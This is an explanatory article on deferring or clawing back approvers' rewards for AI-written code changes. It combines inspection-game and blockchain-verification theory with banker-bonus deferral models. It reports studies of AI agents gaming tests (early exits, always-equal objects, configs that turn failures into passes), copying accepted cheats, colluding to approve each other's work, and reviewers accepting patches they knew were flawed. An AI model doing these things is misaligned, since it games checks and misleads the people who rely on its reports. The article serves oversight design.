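# Deferred and clawback accountability for approvals of AI-proposed changes

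## What does it mean to hold an approver to later outcomes?

Deferred and clawback accountability schemes make the reward for approving a software change depend on what the change does after approval, such as whether it breaks in production, as well as on how it looked at the time. Finance has used the same devices on lenders and bankers. They matter for software now because AI agents write many of the changes and people cannot read them all. At Meta, the number of changes per developer rose 51% in a year, and Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, attribute more than 80% of that rise to AI agents. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. Meta responded by letting an automated system approve low-risk changes. By the time of the paper, the system had reviewed over 535,000 of them and put more than 331,000 into the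 codebase.

### One change, from proposal to production

Suppose an online shop has a refund function that rounds some amounts wrongly, and the shop asks an AI agent to fix it. The agent, called the proposer, writes a change and submits it for approval, usually as a pull request. Each automated test then calls the code with some input and compares the output with an expected value. The share of tests that pass is the pass rate. An approver (a person, another model or an automated pipeline) looks at the change and the test results, and accepts or rejects the change. If the approver accepts it, the change joins the main codebase and goes out to users, often in stages, while engineers watch for problems.

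The proposer can get a perfect pass rate either by fixing the rounding or by writing code that recognises the three or four amounts in the visible tests and returns the expected answers for those, leaving every other refund as wrong as before. The second approach is test gaming, which means making the visible tests pass without doing what they were meant to check. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) studied three cruder methods: ending the test program early with a signal of success, returning an object that counts as equal to anything, and adding a configuration file that turns reported failures into passes. The researchers trained four small open models on whether the tests passed, with prompts that described these tricks. The visible pass rate rose, but the pass rate stayed near zero under a stricter evaluator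 that called the function directly and compared its answers. Prompts that prohibited the tricks delayed and reduced the gaming but did not prevent it.

Three weeks later, a customer of the shop complains about a wrong refund. A developer traces the fault and submits a revert, a later change that undoes the accepted one. The complaint and the revert are later outcomes, meaning evidence about a change that arrives after the approval decision. Another is a regression, where something that worked before the change, such as refunds in euros, fails after it. The shop could also get such evidence outside production by running held-out tests, which check the same requirements but which neither the proposer nor the approver sees before the decision.

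Holding an approver to later outcomes requires choosing an outcome window, the period during which bad outcomes count against the approver. The detection rate *d* is the probability that a gamed change produces a recorded bad outcome within that window. The change can escape detection if, for example, nobody requests a refund of the size that exposes the fault. The false-blame rate *f* is the probability that a sound change has a bad outcome recorded against it, perhaps because a developer reverted a whole batch to remove a fault in another change. A scheme that looks strict can be weak in practice if *d* is low or *f* is high.

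### When approver and proposer share a target

Suppose the approver gets one point for every change it approves that passes the visible tests, and nothing for a rejection. Approving a gamed change that passes those tests scores the same as approving a sound one. Reading the code therefore can't raise the approver's score, and rejecting a change because of what it read can only lower it.

Rewarding approvers for accurate verdicts instead of for approvals doesn't help if the tests still define accuracy. *SWE-Critix* (2026) describes a model that learns to judge coding agents' work under such a rule. It earns +1 for answering yes when the work passes the tests or no when it fails, and −1 otherwise. If a change passes by gaming the tests, approving it earns +1 and rejecting it earns −1, so the correct judgement scores two points lower than the wrong one. How often this happens depends on how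 hard the tests are to game.

The main difficulty is probably not that approvers can't spot gaming. When Hu and colleagues had separate verifier models accept or reject submissions, the verifiers blocked most of the gamed ones, though they also rejected some genuine solutions. Most of the verifiers accepted more gamed code when shown that the tests had passed. Their training reward did not depend on the pass rate, so the pass rate could well have more influence on an approver whose reward does.

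A study published in March 2026 by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, bears on how much an honest approver could add once the tests have passed. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, graded automatically by tests. Four active maintainers of three of those projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without being shown whether a person or an AI had written each one. To account for inconsistency in the maintainers' judgments, the researchers mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so the researchers divided the agents' merge rates by 0.68, which raised a raw rate of 34% to 50%.

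On this adjusted scale, the merge rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after allowing for noise in their decisions. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Newer models were already out when the study was published, as The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* pointed out. The gap may be smaller for later models.

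These results don't measure gaming. The maintainers rejected changes for poor code quality, for breaking other code and for failing to fix the problem, and a change can have any of these faults without the agent having tried to fool a test. Each agent also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor could revise after feedback. The study does show that a competent approver can have good reason to reject a change that passes the tests. METR paid the maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if peers rated their reviews highly, so they lost nothing by rejecting changes they knew had passed. An approver whose income rose with each passing change it accepted would have had a reason to accept them all.

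### After an accepted cheat

A bad approval can also do damage beyond the change itself, because other agents may see what the approver let through. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents on programming problems in which one test had the wrong expected value, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code around the test and gave agents the honest alternative of stopping to explain. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Telling lone agents in one sentence that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted led 30 of 68 to cheat, compared with 4 of 68 agents who saw an empty team record and no such sentence.

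Seeing a teammate's cheat accepted had the larger effect. Of the agents who saw a cheat labeled "accepted" in a shared record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work. Some of the effect carried over to a new problem in the same conversation. The record for this second problem was empty, yet the cheating rate was 70% in the group first shown an accepted cheat and 32% in the group whose first record had also been empty. Models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

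A vigilant approver did surprisingly little to stop this. Vaid put an AI reviewer in charge of the labels, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Each cheat stayed in the shared record, nearly always marked as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one (34%) cheated anyway. A plausible explanation is that the record contained a working method as well as the verdict. The temptation to cheat was probably unusually strong in this set-up, since no honest solution could pass.

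Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included an extra line saying that an audit had overturned the acceptance and penalised the cheater. This resembles a clawback, though the penalty fell on the proposer and no approver lost anything. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. That fits the results, since most of the agents who read about the reversal still copied the cheat. A penalty at the end of an outcome window also can't undo copying that happened during the window.

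### Three ways to tie the reward to the outcome

If the shop wants its approver to care about the refund three weeks later, it has three basic arrangements, which differ in when the approver receives or loses the reward.

With later scoring, the approver keeps whatever it normally receives at approval, and the shop marks the decision as good or bad when the outcome window closes. The mark has consequences only if somebody uses it, for example to set next year's bonus or to choose which reviewing model to deploy. With a withheld reward, the approver receives the reward only if the window closes without a recorded bad outcome. With a clawback, the approver receives the reward at once and must return it if a bad outcome appears.

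| Arrangement | At approval | No bad outcome on record | Bad outcome on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later scoring | Receives 1 | Keeps 1, gets a good mark | Keeps 1, gets a bad mark |
| Withheld reward | Receives nothing | Receives 1 | Receives nothing |
| Clawback | Receives 1 | Keeps 1 | Returns 1 |

On paper, withholding and clawback come to the same totals. The practical differences lie in the waiting and the recovery. A withheld reward makes a careful approver wait as long as a careless one, and may lose some of its pull over that time. A clawback rewards promptly but relies on being able to collect, and an employee may have spent the money or left the company. Designers can also combine the arrangements, or take back more than they gave. In all of these simple versions a rejection earns nothing, which means the approver still has no positive reason to reject; it has only less to gain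 from approving badly. (Whether that is enough depends on *d*, *f* and the size of the penalty.)

### What the reward is

The "1" in the table means quite different things for different approvers.

An employee who is held to the later outcomes of an approval stands to lose pay, or something that leads to pay, such as a promotion. The employee can anticipate a future loss, discount it, argue about it or resign over it.

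A model in training never possesses its reward, which is a number used to adjust the model. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, a rule scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numerical settings that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring answers more likely. The ±1 in *SWE-Critix* is such a score. Withholding it means postponing the weight update until the later outcome is known. Clawing it back means making another update with a negative number. Other updates will have changed the weights in the meantime, and the new update is not guaranteed to return the model to its earlier state.

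The number used to score an approver can also unintentionally train it to reject work without checking, as well as to approve without checking. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) gives an example from training a code judge. In its data, 85% of the candidate programs deserved rejection, so a judge rewarded only for correct verdicts could do well by favouring "reject" without testing anything. In a diagnostic run, the training reward rose while accuracy on separate validation problems stayed between 56% and 58%. To fix this, the paper gave only 0.05 for a correct rejection alone and reserved most of the reward for a counterexample that made the program fail when executed.

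The operator of a deployed pipeline can hold it to later outcomes by extending or withdrawing its permission to approve changes, since the pipeline has no salary and its weights may be frozen. Meta's system does this for changes that come from "runbooks", which are prewritten instructions to an AI agent for one type of job, such as removing dead code. According to Adams and colleagues, a runbook qualifies for automatic approval only with a clean record over the previous 60 days: no production incidents, few reverts, few rejections by people, and enough accepted changes to make the record meaningful. A runbook with a good safety record can get a higher daily limit, up to 2,000 changes, while Meta permanently blocks specific runbooks that have caused incidents. The record belongs to the proposer's instructions and not to the approver, but a bad record removes the pipeline's authority to approve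 those changes without a human, so the approving system loses scope when its past approvals go wrong.

### Telling a model about a penalty

A prompt can also warn a reviewing model that it will lose points if the change later fails. This fourth method is easy to confuse with the other three. No money changes hands, no weights change, and the model keeps its permission to approve unless the operator separately removes it. Any effect comes from how the model responds to the warning.

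AI models sometimes respond to warnings about penalties. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied pairs of AI agents that had begun accepting each other's work without the evidence the rules required. Deducting 10 points for each such acceptance, without explanation, had no significant effect. Adding an audit message that named the violation cut joint acceptance from 83% to 19% in one model, with much smaller drops in the other two. *Prompting Science Report 3* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), which tested older models, found that neither threats nor offers of a tip significantly improved results on difficult benchmarks. These experiments measure how particular models react to a warning, so they are weak evidence about an approver whose pay, weights or permissions actually depend on later outcomes.

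## When does a later penalty make rejection the better choice?

Six quantities determine whether a penalty three weeks away gives the refund shop's approver a reason to reject a suspicious change today. The small model below shows how they combine. It was made for this reference, and its numbers are invented.

Approving gives the approver an immediate reward *b*. A penalty *C* follows with probability *d* (the detection rate) if the change is gamed and *f* (the false-blame rate) if it is sound. The approver doesn't know which it is, and assigns probability *p* to the change being gamed. The discount for delay, *D*, is between 0 and 1. At *D* = 0.5, a loss at the end of the window counts half as much in today's decision as the same loss now. Rejecting gives 0, and the approver chooses whichever option is worth more on average.

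### The break-even point

To the approver, the chance of a recorded bad outcome is *p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*. Approval is therefore worth

*b* − *D* × *C* × (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

and rejection is better when this falls below zero. Solving for *p*, the approver rejects when

*p* > (*b* / (*D* × *C*) − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

as long as *d* is larger than *f*. (If sound changes drew blame as often as gamed ones, suspicion would be no reason to reject.)

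The first case is a clawback that takes back only the reward, so *C* = *b*. With *b* = 1, a detection probability of *d* = 0.6 and no discount, an approver that is certain a change is gamed still expects 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 from approving it and 0 from rejecting it, so it approves. Better detection can't make rejection the better choice, because the approver keeps the reward if the gaming goes undetected and otherwise ends up where rejection would have left it. With perfect detection and no discount, the two options tie.

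When rejecting earns nothing, the approver will reject only if the penalty is larger than the reward. With *d* = 0.6 and no delay, the penalty has to be more than 1.67 times the reward before the approver will reject even a change it knows is gamed. The alternative is to reward rejections. If a rejection earned 0.5 and the false-blame rate were 5%, the plain clawback would lead the approver to reject once its belief that the change was gamed passed 82%.

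### What delay and noise do to the threshold

If the penalty is five times the reward, with *d* = 0.6, *f* = 0.05 and no discount, the approver will accept up to a 20% chance of a recorded bad outcome, because *b* / (*D* × *C*) is 0.2. That chance is 5% for a sound change and 60% for a gamed one, so the approver switches to rejecting when they believe there is a 27% chance that the change is gamed.

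| Case | Approver rejects when its belief exceeds |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 27% |
| Discount *D* falls from 1 to 0.5 | 64% |
| Detection rate falls from 0.6 to 0.3 | 60% |
| False-blame rate rises from 0.05 to 0.15 | 11% |
| False-blame rate rises from 0.05 to 0.25 | Rejects everything |

Delay and missed detection make the approver more willing to approve, while false blame makes it less willing. In the last row, even a change that is certain to be sound carries a 25% chance of blame. The approver will accept at most 20%, so it rejects every change, whatever it learns about it. A shop that judges its approver by how often it rejects changes could easily mistake this for vigilance.

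Two faults can also largely offset each other's effect on the threshold while weakening the approver's incentive to be right. With *D* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.3, the threshold is 33%, close to the starting case. But approving a sound change is then worth only 0.75 more to the approver than approving a gamed one, down from 2.75 in the starting case.

### Larger penalties, and caps on them

*D* and *C* appear in the formula only as a product, so a larger penalty can fully offset delay. If *D* halves, doubling *C* to 10 brings the threshold back to 27%.

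Raising the penalty to offset missed detection also leaves less room for false blame in the records. With *d* = 0.3, a penalty of about 8.5 restores the 27% threshold, but the approver then accepts at most a 12% chance of a recorded bad outcome. A false-blame rate above 12% would make it reject every change, whereas in the starting case it could tolerate a rate of up to 20%.

Real penalties also have ceilings. An employee can't lose much more than pay and a job, and a pipeline can't lose more than its permission to approve. If the shop can take at most 5, halving *D* leaves the threshold at 64%, and once *D* falls below one third, the approver accepts changes it knows are gamed. A shop that has hit the ceiling can still lower the reward for approving. Only the ratio of reward to penalty matters for the threshold, so halving *b* does as much as doubling *C*. But a smaller reward also gives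 the approver less reason to do the work at all.

### Clawback and withholding come apart under delay

Discounting for delay raises the approver's threshold under clawback but not under deferral. Suppose the shop withholds the reward and delivers it, along with any penalty, when the window closes. Approval is then worth *D* × (*b* − *C* × the chance of a recorded bad outcome). Since *D* multiplies the whole expression, it can't change whether the result is above or below zero. With *C* = 5, the threshold stays at 27% however heavily the approver discounts. Under clawback, the same delay raised it to 64%.

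Withholding is therefore the better design if rejecting pays nothing, though without a further penalty it has the same flaw as the plain clawback, since approving can never be worth less than zero. Withholding can be worse when rejecting has an immediate benefit. Suppose each rejection pays 0.5 at once and *D* = 0.5. Approving a certainly sound change is worth 0.5 × (1 − 5 × 0.05) = 0.375, so the approver rejects every change. Even with no false blame, approving it would only be worth as much as rejecting it. Under clawback with the same numbers, approving the sound change is worth 0.875, and the threshold is 27%.

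Even when no money is involved, an approver faces the same choice if rejecting lets them close the task and go home, but approving means answering questions for weeks. A shop that pays for rejections can avoid the problem by making that payment at the end of the window too.

### Is the change worth reading?

So far the approver has simply had a belief *p*. To form one, it has to read the change, at a cost *k* in time or computing. Let *q* be the share of changes that are gamed, and suppose for now that reading always reveals gaming. An approver who approves without reading expects *b* − *D* × *C* × (*q* × *d* + (1 − *q*) × *f*). One who reads, and rejects only the gamed changes, expects (1 − *q*) × (*b* − *D* × *C* × *f*) − *k*. The false-blame terms cancel when one is subtracted from the other, and reading beats approving blindly only if

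*k* < *q* × (*D* × *C* × *d* − *b*)

In the starting case with 2% of changes gamed, the right-hand side is 0.02 × (3 − 1) = 0.04. For a developer who earns ten dollars per approval, that is 40 cents, or about half a minute of work at 50 dollars an hour. Few changes can be read properly in that time. A developer who doesn't read a change can judge it only by the 2% average, which is far below the 27% threshold for rejection, and so approves everything.

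Delay affects the limit more than it affected the threshold. Halving either *D* or *d* cuts the limit from 0.04 to 0.01, because the expected penalty shrinks while the reward for approving stays the same. Under the plain clawback the limit is negative, so the approver wouldn't act on what it read even if reading took no effort.

Reading is also imperfect. If it reveals only half of the gamed changes, the limit halves. And noticing a fault doesn't always lead to a rejection. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models on plausible but wrong patches. At its high effort setting, the Haiku model accepted 28 wrong patches, but it had identified the defect in its own review in 16 of those cases, so more reading would not have helped there.

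AI reviewers can do this kind of arithmetic when they are told how much time checks and missed errors take. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check short financial briefs, each with either no error or one planted wrong figure. The prompt counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. Nine lookups covered every figure, so a full check saved time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs had an error. When told the rate was 2%, the reviewer checked nothing in three quarters of the briefs. At 5% it checked every figure about half the time, and at 10% or more it always did.

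The reviewer's belief about the error rate strongly affected the results. When the true rate was 30% but the prompt gave it as 3%, 29 of 40 reviews made no lookup, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs. None got through when the prompt gave the true rate. Adding an instruction to treat the stated record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the figure unverified and then checked nothing. The costs were only text in a prompt, but the experiment suggests that an approver who thinks gaming is rare will skip the reading, and that a general warning won't change this.

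### When the proposer adapts

The share *q* won't stay fixed if the proposer learns from which changes get approved. Game theorists have studied this situation since the 1960s as the inspection game. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys its uses in arms control, auditing and environmental monitoring.

In the standard inspection game, one player chooses whether to break a rule and the other chooses whether to inspect. Inspecting has a cost, but catching a violation earns a larger reward. If nobody breaks the rule, the inspector gains nothing by inspecting and stops. Breaking the rule then becomes worthwhile, which makes inspecting worthwhile again. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so in the only equilibrium both players randomise, each at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between their two options. The violation rate therefore equals the inspection cost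 divided by the inspector's reward for a catch, and the inspection rate equals the violator's gain divided by the violator's penalty.

In the equilibrium of the inspection game, a harsher penalty for violators oddly reduces inspections but not violations, because inspectors need to do less to keep violators in check (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025, *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*).

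The refund shop's model has the same structure. The approver's gain from catching a gamed change is the expected penalty avoided minus the reward given up, which is initially 3 − 1 = 2. If reading a change lowers the approver's payoff by 0.1, gaming settles at 5% of changes, because the approver stops reading below that rate and reads everything above it. Punishing the proposer more severely doesn't change the rate, but raising the approver's penalty from 5 to 10 lowers it to 2%. This is a fairly strong theoretical argument for putting the later penalty on the approver as well as the proposer.

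People follow the theory only partly. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, had 196 people play a version in which some could steal from each other and others could pay to inspect them. Each theft gained the thief 5 points, and the fine was either 6 or 25. In equilibrium, the larger fine should have left theft at 50% and cut inspection from 83% to 20%, but both theft and inspection fell. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, raised the inspectors' reward in an experiment with 200 people. Theft fell, as the theory predicts, but inspection rose, which the theory does not predict.

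Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, trained AI models in a related game, where a solver writes code and an auditor decides whether to flag it. In their formula, misconduct is more common when flagging correct work costs the auditor something. If a catch earns the auditor 10 and an audit costs 1, the equilibrium rate of misconduct is 10%. Adding a cost of 2 for each false alarm raises it to 25%, because the auditor needs more violations to make auditing worthwhile. Learning agents don't reliably move towards this equilibrium, so the researchers used a second algorithm to keep adjusting both sides' rewards during training. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, this cut coding hallucinations (wrong answers where the model should have abstained) by up to 52%.

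An inspector who can commit to an inspection rate in advance avoids much of the problem. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses an inspector with a limited number of inspections to use over time. If the inspector commits to the equilibrium strategy, the other side complies for as long as inspections remain. The shop could do something similar by setting its pipeline to send a fixed share of changes, chosen at random, for a full read regardless of the approver's preference. The approver would then read because of a rule rather than an incentive, so somebody would have to check that the reading happens.

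### The verifier's dilemma

Blockchain designers call the same problem the verifier's dilemma. If checking works, nobody cheats, and checking is then a waste of money. *It Takes Two* (2024) proves that no incentive scheme can have an equilibrium in which prover and verifier are both always honest. The closest blockchain parallel to software approval is the "optimistic rollup", in which one party posts the result of a computation and others have a limited period to challenge it before it becomes final.

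Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, calculate the rate of false claims in such a system as the cost of a check divided by the sum of the checker's reward for catching a false claim and its loss if one gets through. With a check that costs $1, a $1 million reward and a $100,000 stake, fewer than one claim in a million is false, so the dilemma hardly matters there. The shop's approver, who spends 0.1 to gain 2, is in a much worse position.

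Adding checkers doesn't help. In the same example, a single checker checks 99.9% of the time. With twelve, each checks only 44% of the time. The chance that at least one checks stays the same, but false claims become nearly four times as common. A shop that adds reviewers who share the credit for a catch may get a similar result.

*opML* (2024), which applies the rollup idea to machine-learning computations, points out that a party cheating less often than the equilibrium rate never gets caught, because a rational validator never checks.

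Larger stakes can push that rate down, but not to zero. In the shop's model with *k* = 0.1, reading is the better choice at *q* = 0.02 only if the penalty is more than 10 times the reward for approving. If gaming falls to one change in a thousand, the penalty has to be more than 168 times the reward. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version for people who check AI output. Under any payment rule that depends only on how accurate the final work is, the payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as AI errors become rarer. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) likewise finds that simply rewarding verifiers for catching cheats fails whenever the reward has an upper bound. So an approver whose liability is capped will at some point stop reading because the proposer has improved, and the remaining gamed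 changes will go through.

### Planting known-bad changes

One remedy is for the shop to slip changes it knows are bad into the approver's queue, so that there is always something to find. It can then penalise the approver for accepting any of them and stop those changes before they reach the codebase.

Planted changes avoid both weaknesses of later outcomes, because the shop knows the right answer immediately. Suppose 2% of the queue is planted and accepting a plant brings the usual penalty of 5 at once. The approver loses a net 4 on each plant it accepts, which adds 0.02 × 4 = 0.08 to the value of reading. The limit on reading cost rises from 0.04 to about 0.12 in the starting case and from 0.01 to about 0.09 with *D* = 0.5, a larger proportional increase because the later penalty is weaker there.

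Yin and colleagues' solution works this way. They pay the checker a bonus for each planted item, or "sentinel task", the checker gets right. In their simplest example, the checker's effort equals the share of planted tasks multiplied by the bonus's value to the checker, so it does not depend on the AI's error rate. Mamageishvili and Felten reach the same conclusion: if the system's designer posts false claims slightly more often than the equilibrium rate, checking always pays.

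The cost of this depends on how rare the planted changes are. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) describes TrueBit, a system for outsourcing blockchain computations, which forces an error about once in every thousand tasks. The reward for catching an error therefore has to be roughly a thousand times the cost of a check. The designers estimated that whoever requested a computation would pay a verification tax of 500% to 5,000% of the cost of the task. Rewards that large also attract fraud. In one of their examples, a participant submits a wrong answer, forfeits a deposit of 10 ether (Ethereum's currency), reports the error under another name and collects a jackpot of 1,000 ether. The shop would face a milder problem if its approver found out which changes were planted, because the approver could reject those and approve the rest without checking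 them.

*A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) dropped the forced errors and jackpots. It has several chosen parties each submit an answer and starts a dispute when they disagree, so nobody can pass by staying silent. Lee (2025), in *Looking for Attention*, keeps the random test but needs no false claim. A randomly chosen validator must supply two values that only someone who had done the computation would know, or lose part of its deposit. In Lee's model, testing in under 1% of rounds with penalties below 1,000 dollars is enough to keep validators attentive. For the refund change, the shop could ask the approver what the new code returns for an unusual amount. A correct answer would show that the approver examined the code, but not that it would reject a bad change.

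Penalties and planted errors seem to work best together. *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design* (Reynouard, Gorelkina and Laraki, 2024) models groups of honest, selfish and faulty validators. With fines alone, honest checking is an equilibrium that survives small changes in that mix. Adding planted errors makes it survive any mix in which the selfish and faulty validators stay below set limits.

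These blockchain results are all theoretical, and the practical evidence comes mostly from people looking at images. Many countries require airports to project stored pictures of weapons onto X-ray images of real bags, partly because screeners see so few real threats. People miss more targets when targets are rare, whatever their incentives. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage task in which the miss rate rose four-fold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews eye-tracking work in which searchers also looked at fewer objects per image when targets were rare.

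Planting more targets should counter this, but in the breast-screening study, inserted test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. Planting could still help a single approver, but a team that can add a second independent approver may do as well that way.

Planted errors also have to look like real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, warn that visible artefacts in the projected images could make the method less effective. With one to nine lookups, Lijo's reviewer caught 89% of the figures copied from another company, which left a telltale duplicate in the draft, but only 44% to 67% of each other type of planted error. An organisation that planted mostly easy errors would overestimate its approver's detection rate.

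Yin and colleagues suggest reusing past AI mistakes that people have already corrected, which keeps the planted mistakes realistic. For test gaming, this limits the shop to planting tricks it has already caught. The shop should also keep the planted mistakes out of any record that proposers can read, since some agents in Vaid's experiments copied even rejected cheats.

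## How long should the reward be withheld?

Planted changes test an approver immediately, but only on faults the shop already knows about. For other faults the shop has to wait, and so far the three-week outcome window has been an assumption. A longer window gives faults more time to appear, but it also delays any withheld reward. The economists Florian Hoffmann, Roman Inderst and Marcus Opp have worked out this trade-off for bankers' bonuses in three papers.

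### One task shows at once, the other doesn't

*Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2015) models a bank employee with two tasks. One is acquisition, or finding a customer or a deal, and the bank sees at once whether it succeeded. The other is diligence, such as screening the borrower properly, which the bank can't observe directly. The bank can only watch for a bad event, such as a default, which occurs at a lower rate after diligent work than after careless work.

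In software, passing the visible tests resembles acquisition, careful review resembles diligence, and a production failure or revert resembles the default. The analogy is loose in places. The bank employee does both tasks, whereas a proposer gets the tests to pass and a separate approver reviews the change. The model also has no counterpart to rejecting a change. But the information problem is the same, because a good result on the first day shows that the visible task is done but provides very little evidence of diligence.

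Each month without a bad event is further evidence of diligence. Suppose bad events occur at a rate of 2% a month after careful review and 10% a month after careless review (invented numbers again). After one month, 98% of carefully reviewed changes and 90% of carelessly reviewed ones have a clean record. After 20 months the figures are 67% and 14%, so a clean record is about five times as likely after careful review. A careless approver would then rarely collect the bonus by luck, so a smaller bonus is enough to make care worthwhile.

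Waiting has a cost because, in the model, the employee is assumed to be more impatient than the bank. Employees often can't borrow as easily as a bank can, and a loan against the future bonus would weaken the incentive the bonus was meant to create. A dollar paid in two years therefore costs the bank more than it is worth to the employee.

The bank adds an up-front bonus for landing a deal only if deals take a lot of effort to land and the bank is content with fairly low diligence. Otherwise the deferred bonus is reason enough to look for deals, since the employee can't earn it without first landing one. If the same logic holds for software, an immediate reward for each approval makes sense mainly where getting changes through is hard and careful review matters little.

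### The cheapest date

The date is easiest to derive if we assume two levels of effort, careful and careless, and one bonus, which the approver receives at date *T* if no bad event has occurred. As before, *k* is the cost of reading the change carefully. The difference between the event rates under the two levels of effort is *g*, and the difference between the approver's discount rate and the employer's is *h*.

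Let *V* be what the bonus is worth today to a careful approver, allowing for both the wait and the chance of bad luck. A careless approver's chance of reaching *T* with a clean record is lower by a factor of *e*^(−*gT*), so the same bonus is worth only *V* × *e*^(−*gT*) to them. Care pays if the difference covers its cost:

*V* × (1 − *e*^(−*gT*)) ≥ *k*

The employer is more patient, so the same future payment costs it *V* × *e*^(*hT*) in today's terms. With *V* as low as the condition allows, the employer's cost is

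*k* × *e*^(*hT*) / (1 − *e*^(−*gT*))

As *T* increases, the top of this fraction grows at the constant rate *h*. The bottom grows at the rate *g* / (*e*^(*gT*) − 1), which is very high at first and falls towards zero as the evidence accumulates. Waiting is worthwhile until the two rates are equal, which happens at

*T* = ln(1 + *g*/*h*) / *g*

In the example, *g* is 0.08 per month. If *h* is 0.02 per month, *T* is about 20 months. If the approver is more impatient and *h* is 0.05 per month, *T* is about 12 months.

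*Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay* has a more general formula, in which the employee chooses the probability of getting the low event rate. It reduces to the one above when that probability is 1. If acquisition is easy and the bank settles for a probability of one half, the best date in the first example moves from 20 months to 26, because inducing less diligence takes a smaller bonus, which is cheaper to delay.

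The table gives the employer's cost as a multiple of *k* for several dates.

| Months withheld | Cost when *h* = 0.02 | Cost when *h* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3 | 13.7 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| 36 | 2.2 | 6.4 |
| 60 | 3.3 | 20.3 |

Paying after one month is very expensive, because a careless approver is nearly as likely to collect as a careful one. Near the best date, though, the cost changes slowly. This bears on an objection by the economist Ernst-Ludwig von Thadden. Von Thadden (2019), in *The economics of deferral and clawback requirements*, a discussion of a draft of the third paper, asks whether a manager's impatience wouldn't be private information. It probably would be. But an employer who withholds for 20 months when 12 would have been best pays only about 15% more than necessary, and one who makes the opposite mistake pays about 10% more.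 (How strongly real employees discount deferred pay is an empirical matter, on which experiments with loan officers give some evidence.)

As *h* approaches zero, the best date moves later without limit, but slowly, from 55 months at *h* = 0.001 to 84 months at *h* = 0.0001. When *h* is zero, there is no best date, because each further month makes the bonus slightly cheaper. Most of the saving still comes early. With no difference in impatience, the bonus costs 1.25 times *k* at 20 months and 1.06 times *k* at 36 months.

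Faster evidence shortens the wait. If the event rates differ by 0.5 per month, the best wait at *h* = 0.02 is six and a half months. The wait never exceeds 1/*h*, which is 50 months here, however slow the evidence is.

The formula doesn't include the overall rate of bad events. If the monthly rates were 10% and 18% instead of 2% and 10%, the best date and the expected cost would stay the same. But a careful approver would then collect the bonus 13% of the time instead of 67%, so the bonus would have to be five times as large. That would be a serious problem for most real employers and employees, though not for an employer with no limit on what it can pay and an approver who doesn't mind risk.

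### Many changes at once

An approver usually handles many changes, and covering them with a single bonus shortens the delay and lowers the cost. Suppose an approver reviews ten similar changes and gets the bonus only if none of them has a bad event. If failures are independent, the difference in event rates between careful and careless work is ten times as large, or 0.8 per month. At *h* = 0.02, the best withholding period falls from 20 months to under five, and the cost per change falls from 1.87 times *k* to about 1.12 times. The bonus also deters the approver from being careless on only some of the ten.

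The weakness is the all-or-nothing condition. With a 2% monthly event rate for each change, even a careful approver has ten clean records at the payment date only about 40% of the time. Failures are also often related, as when a developer reverts a whole batch, so ten changes then provide less evidence than ten independent ones would.

### Evidence that arrives unevenly

The formula assumes constant event rates. *Only Time Will Tell* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021, revised from a 2019 working paper) presents a more general theory that covers good news, bad news, and signals that arrive continuously or in bursts.

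The theory scores each possible record as 1 minus its likelihood ratio, which is the record's probability after careless work divided by its probability after careful work. A record that is equally likely either way scores 0, and one that careless work could never have produced scores 1. In the two-level example, a clean record at date *T* scores 1 − *e*^(−*gT*), which is the denominator of the cost fraction.

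Informativeness at a given date is the highest score that any record can reach by that date. It never falls over time, because the employer has the whole record and can ignore a late signal that is too noisy. It stops rising during any period in which careful and careless work fail at the same rate. So if careless approvals mostly fail in the first few weeks, waiting for a year adds little.

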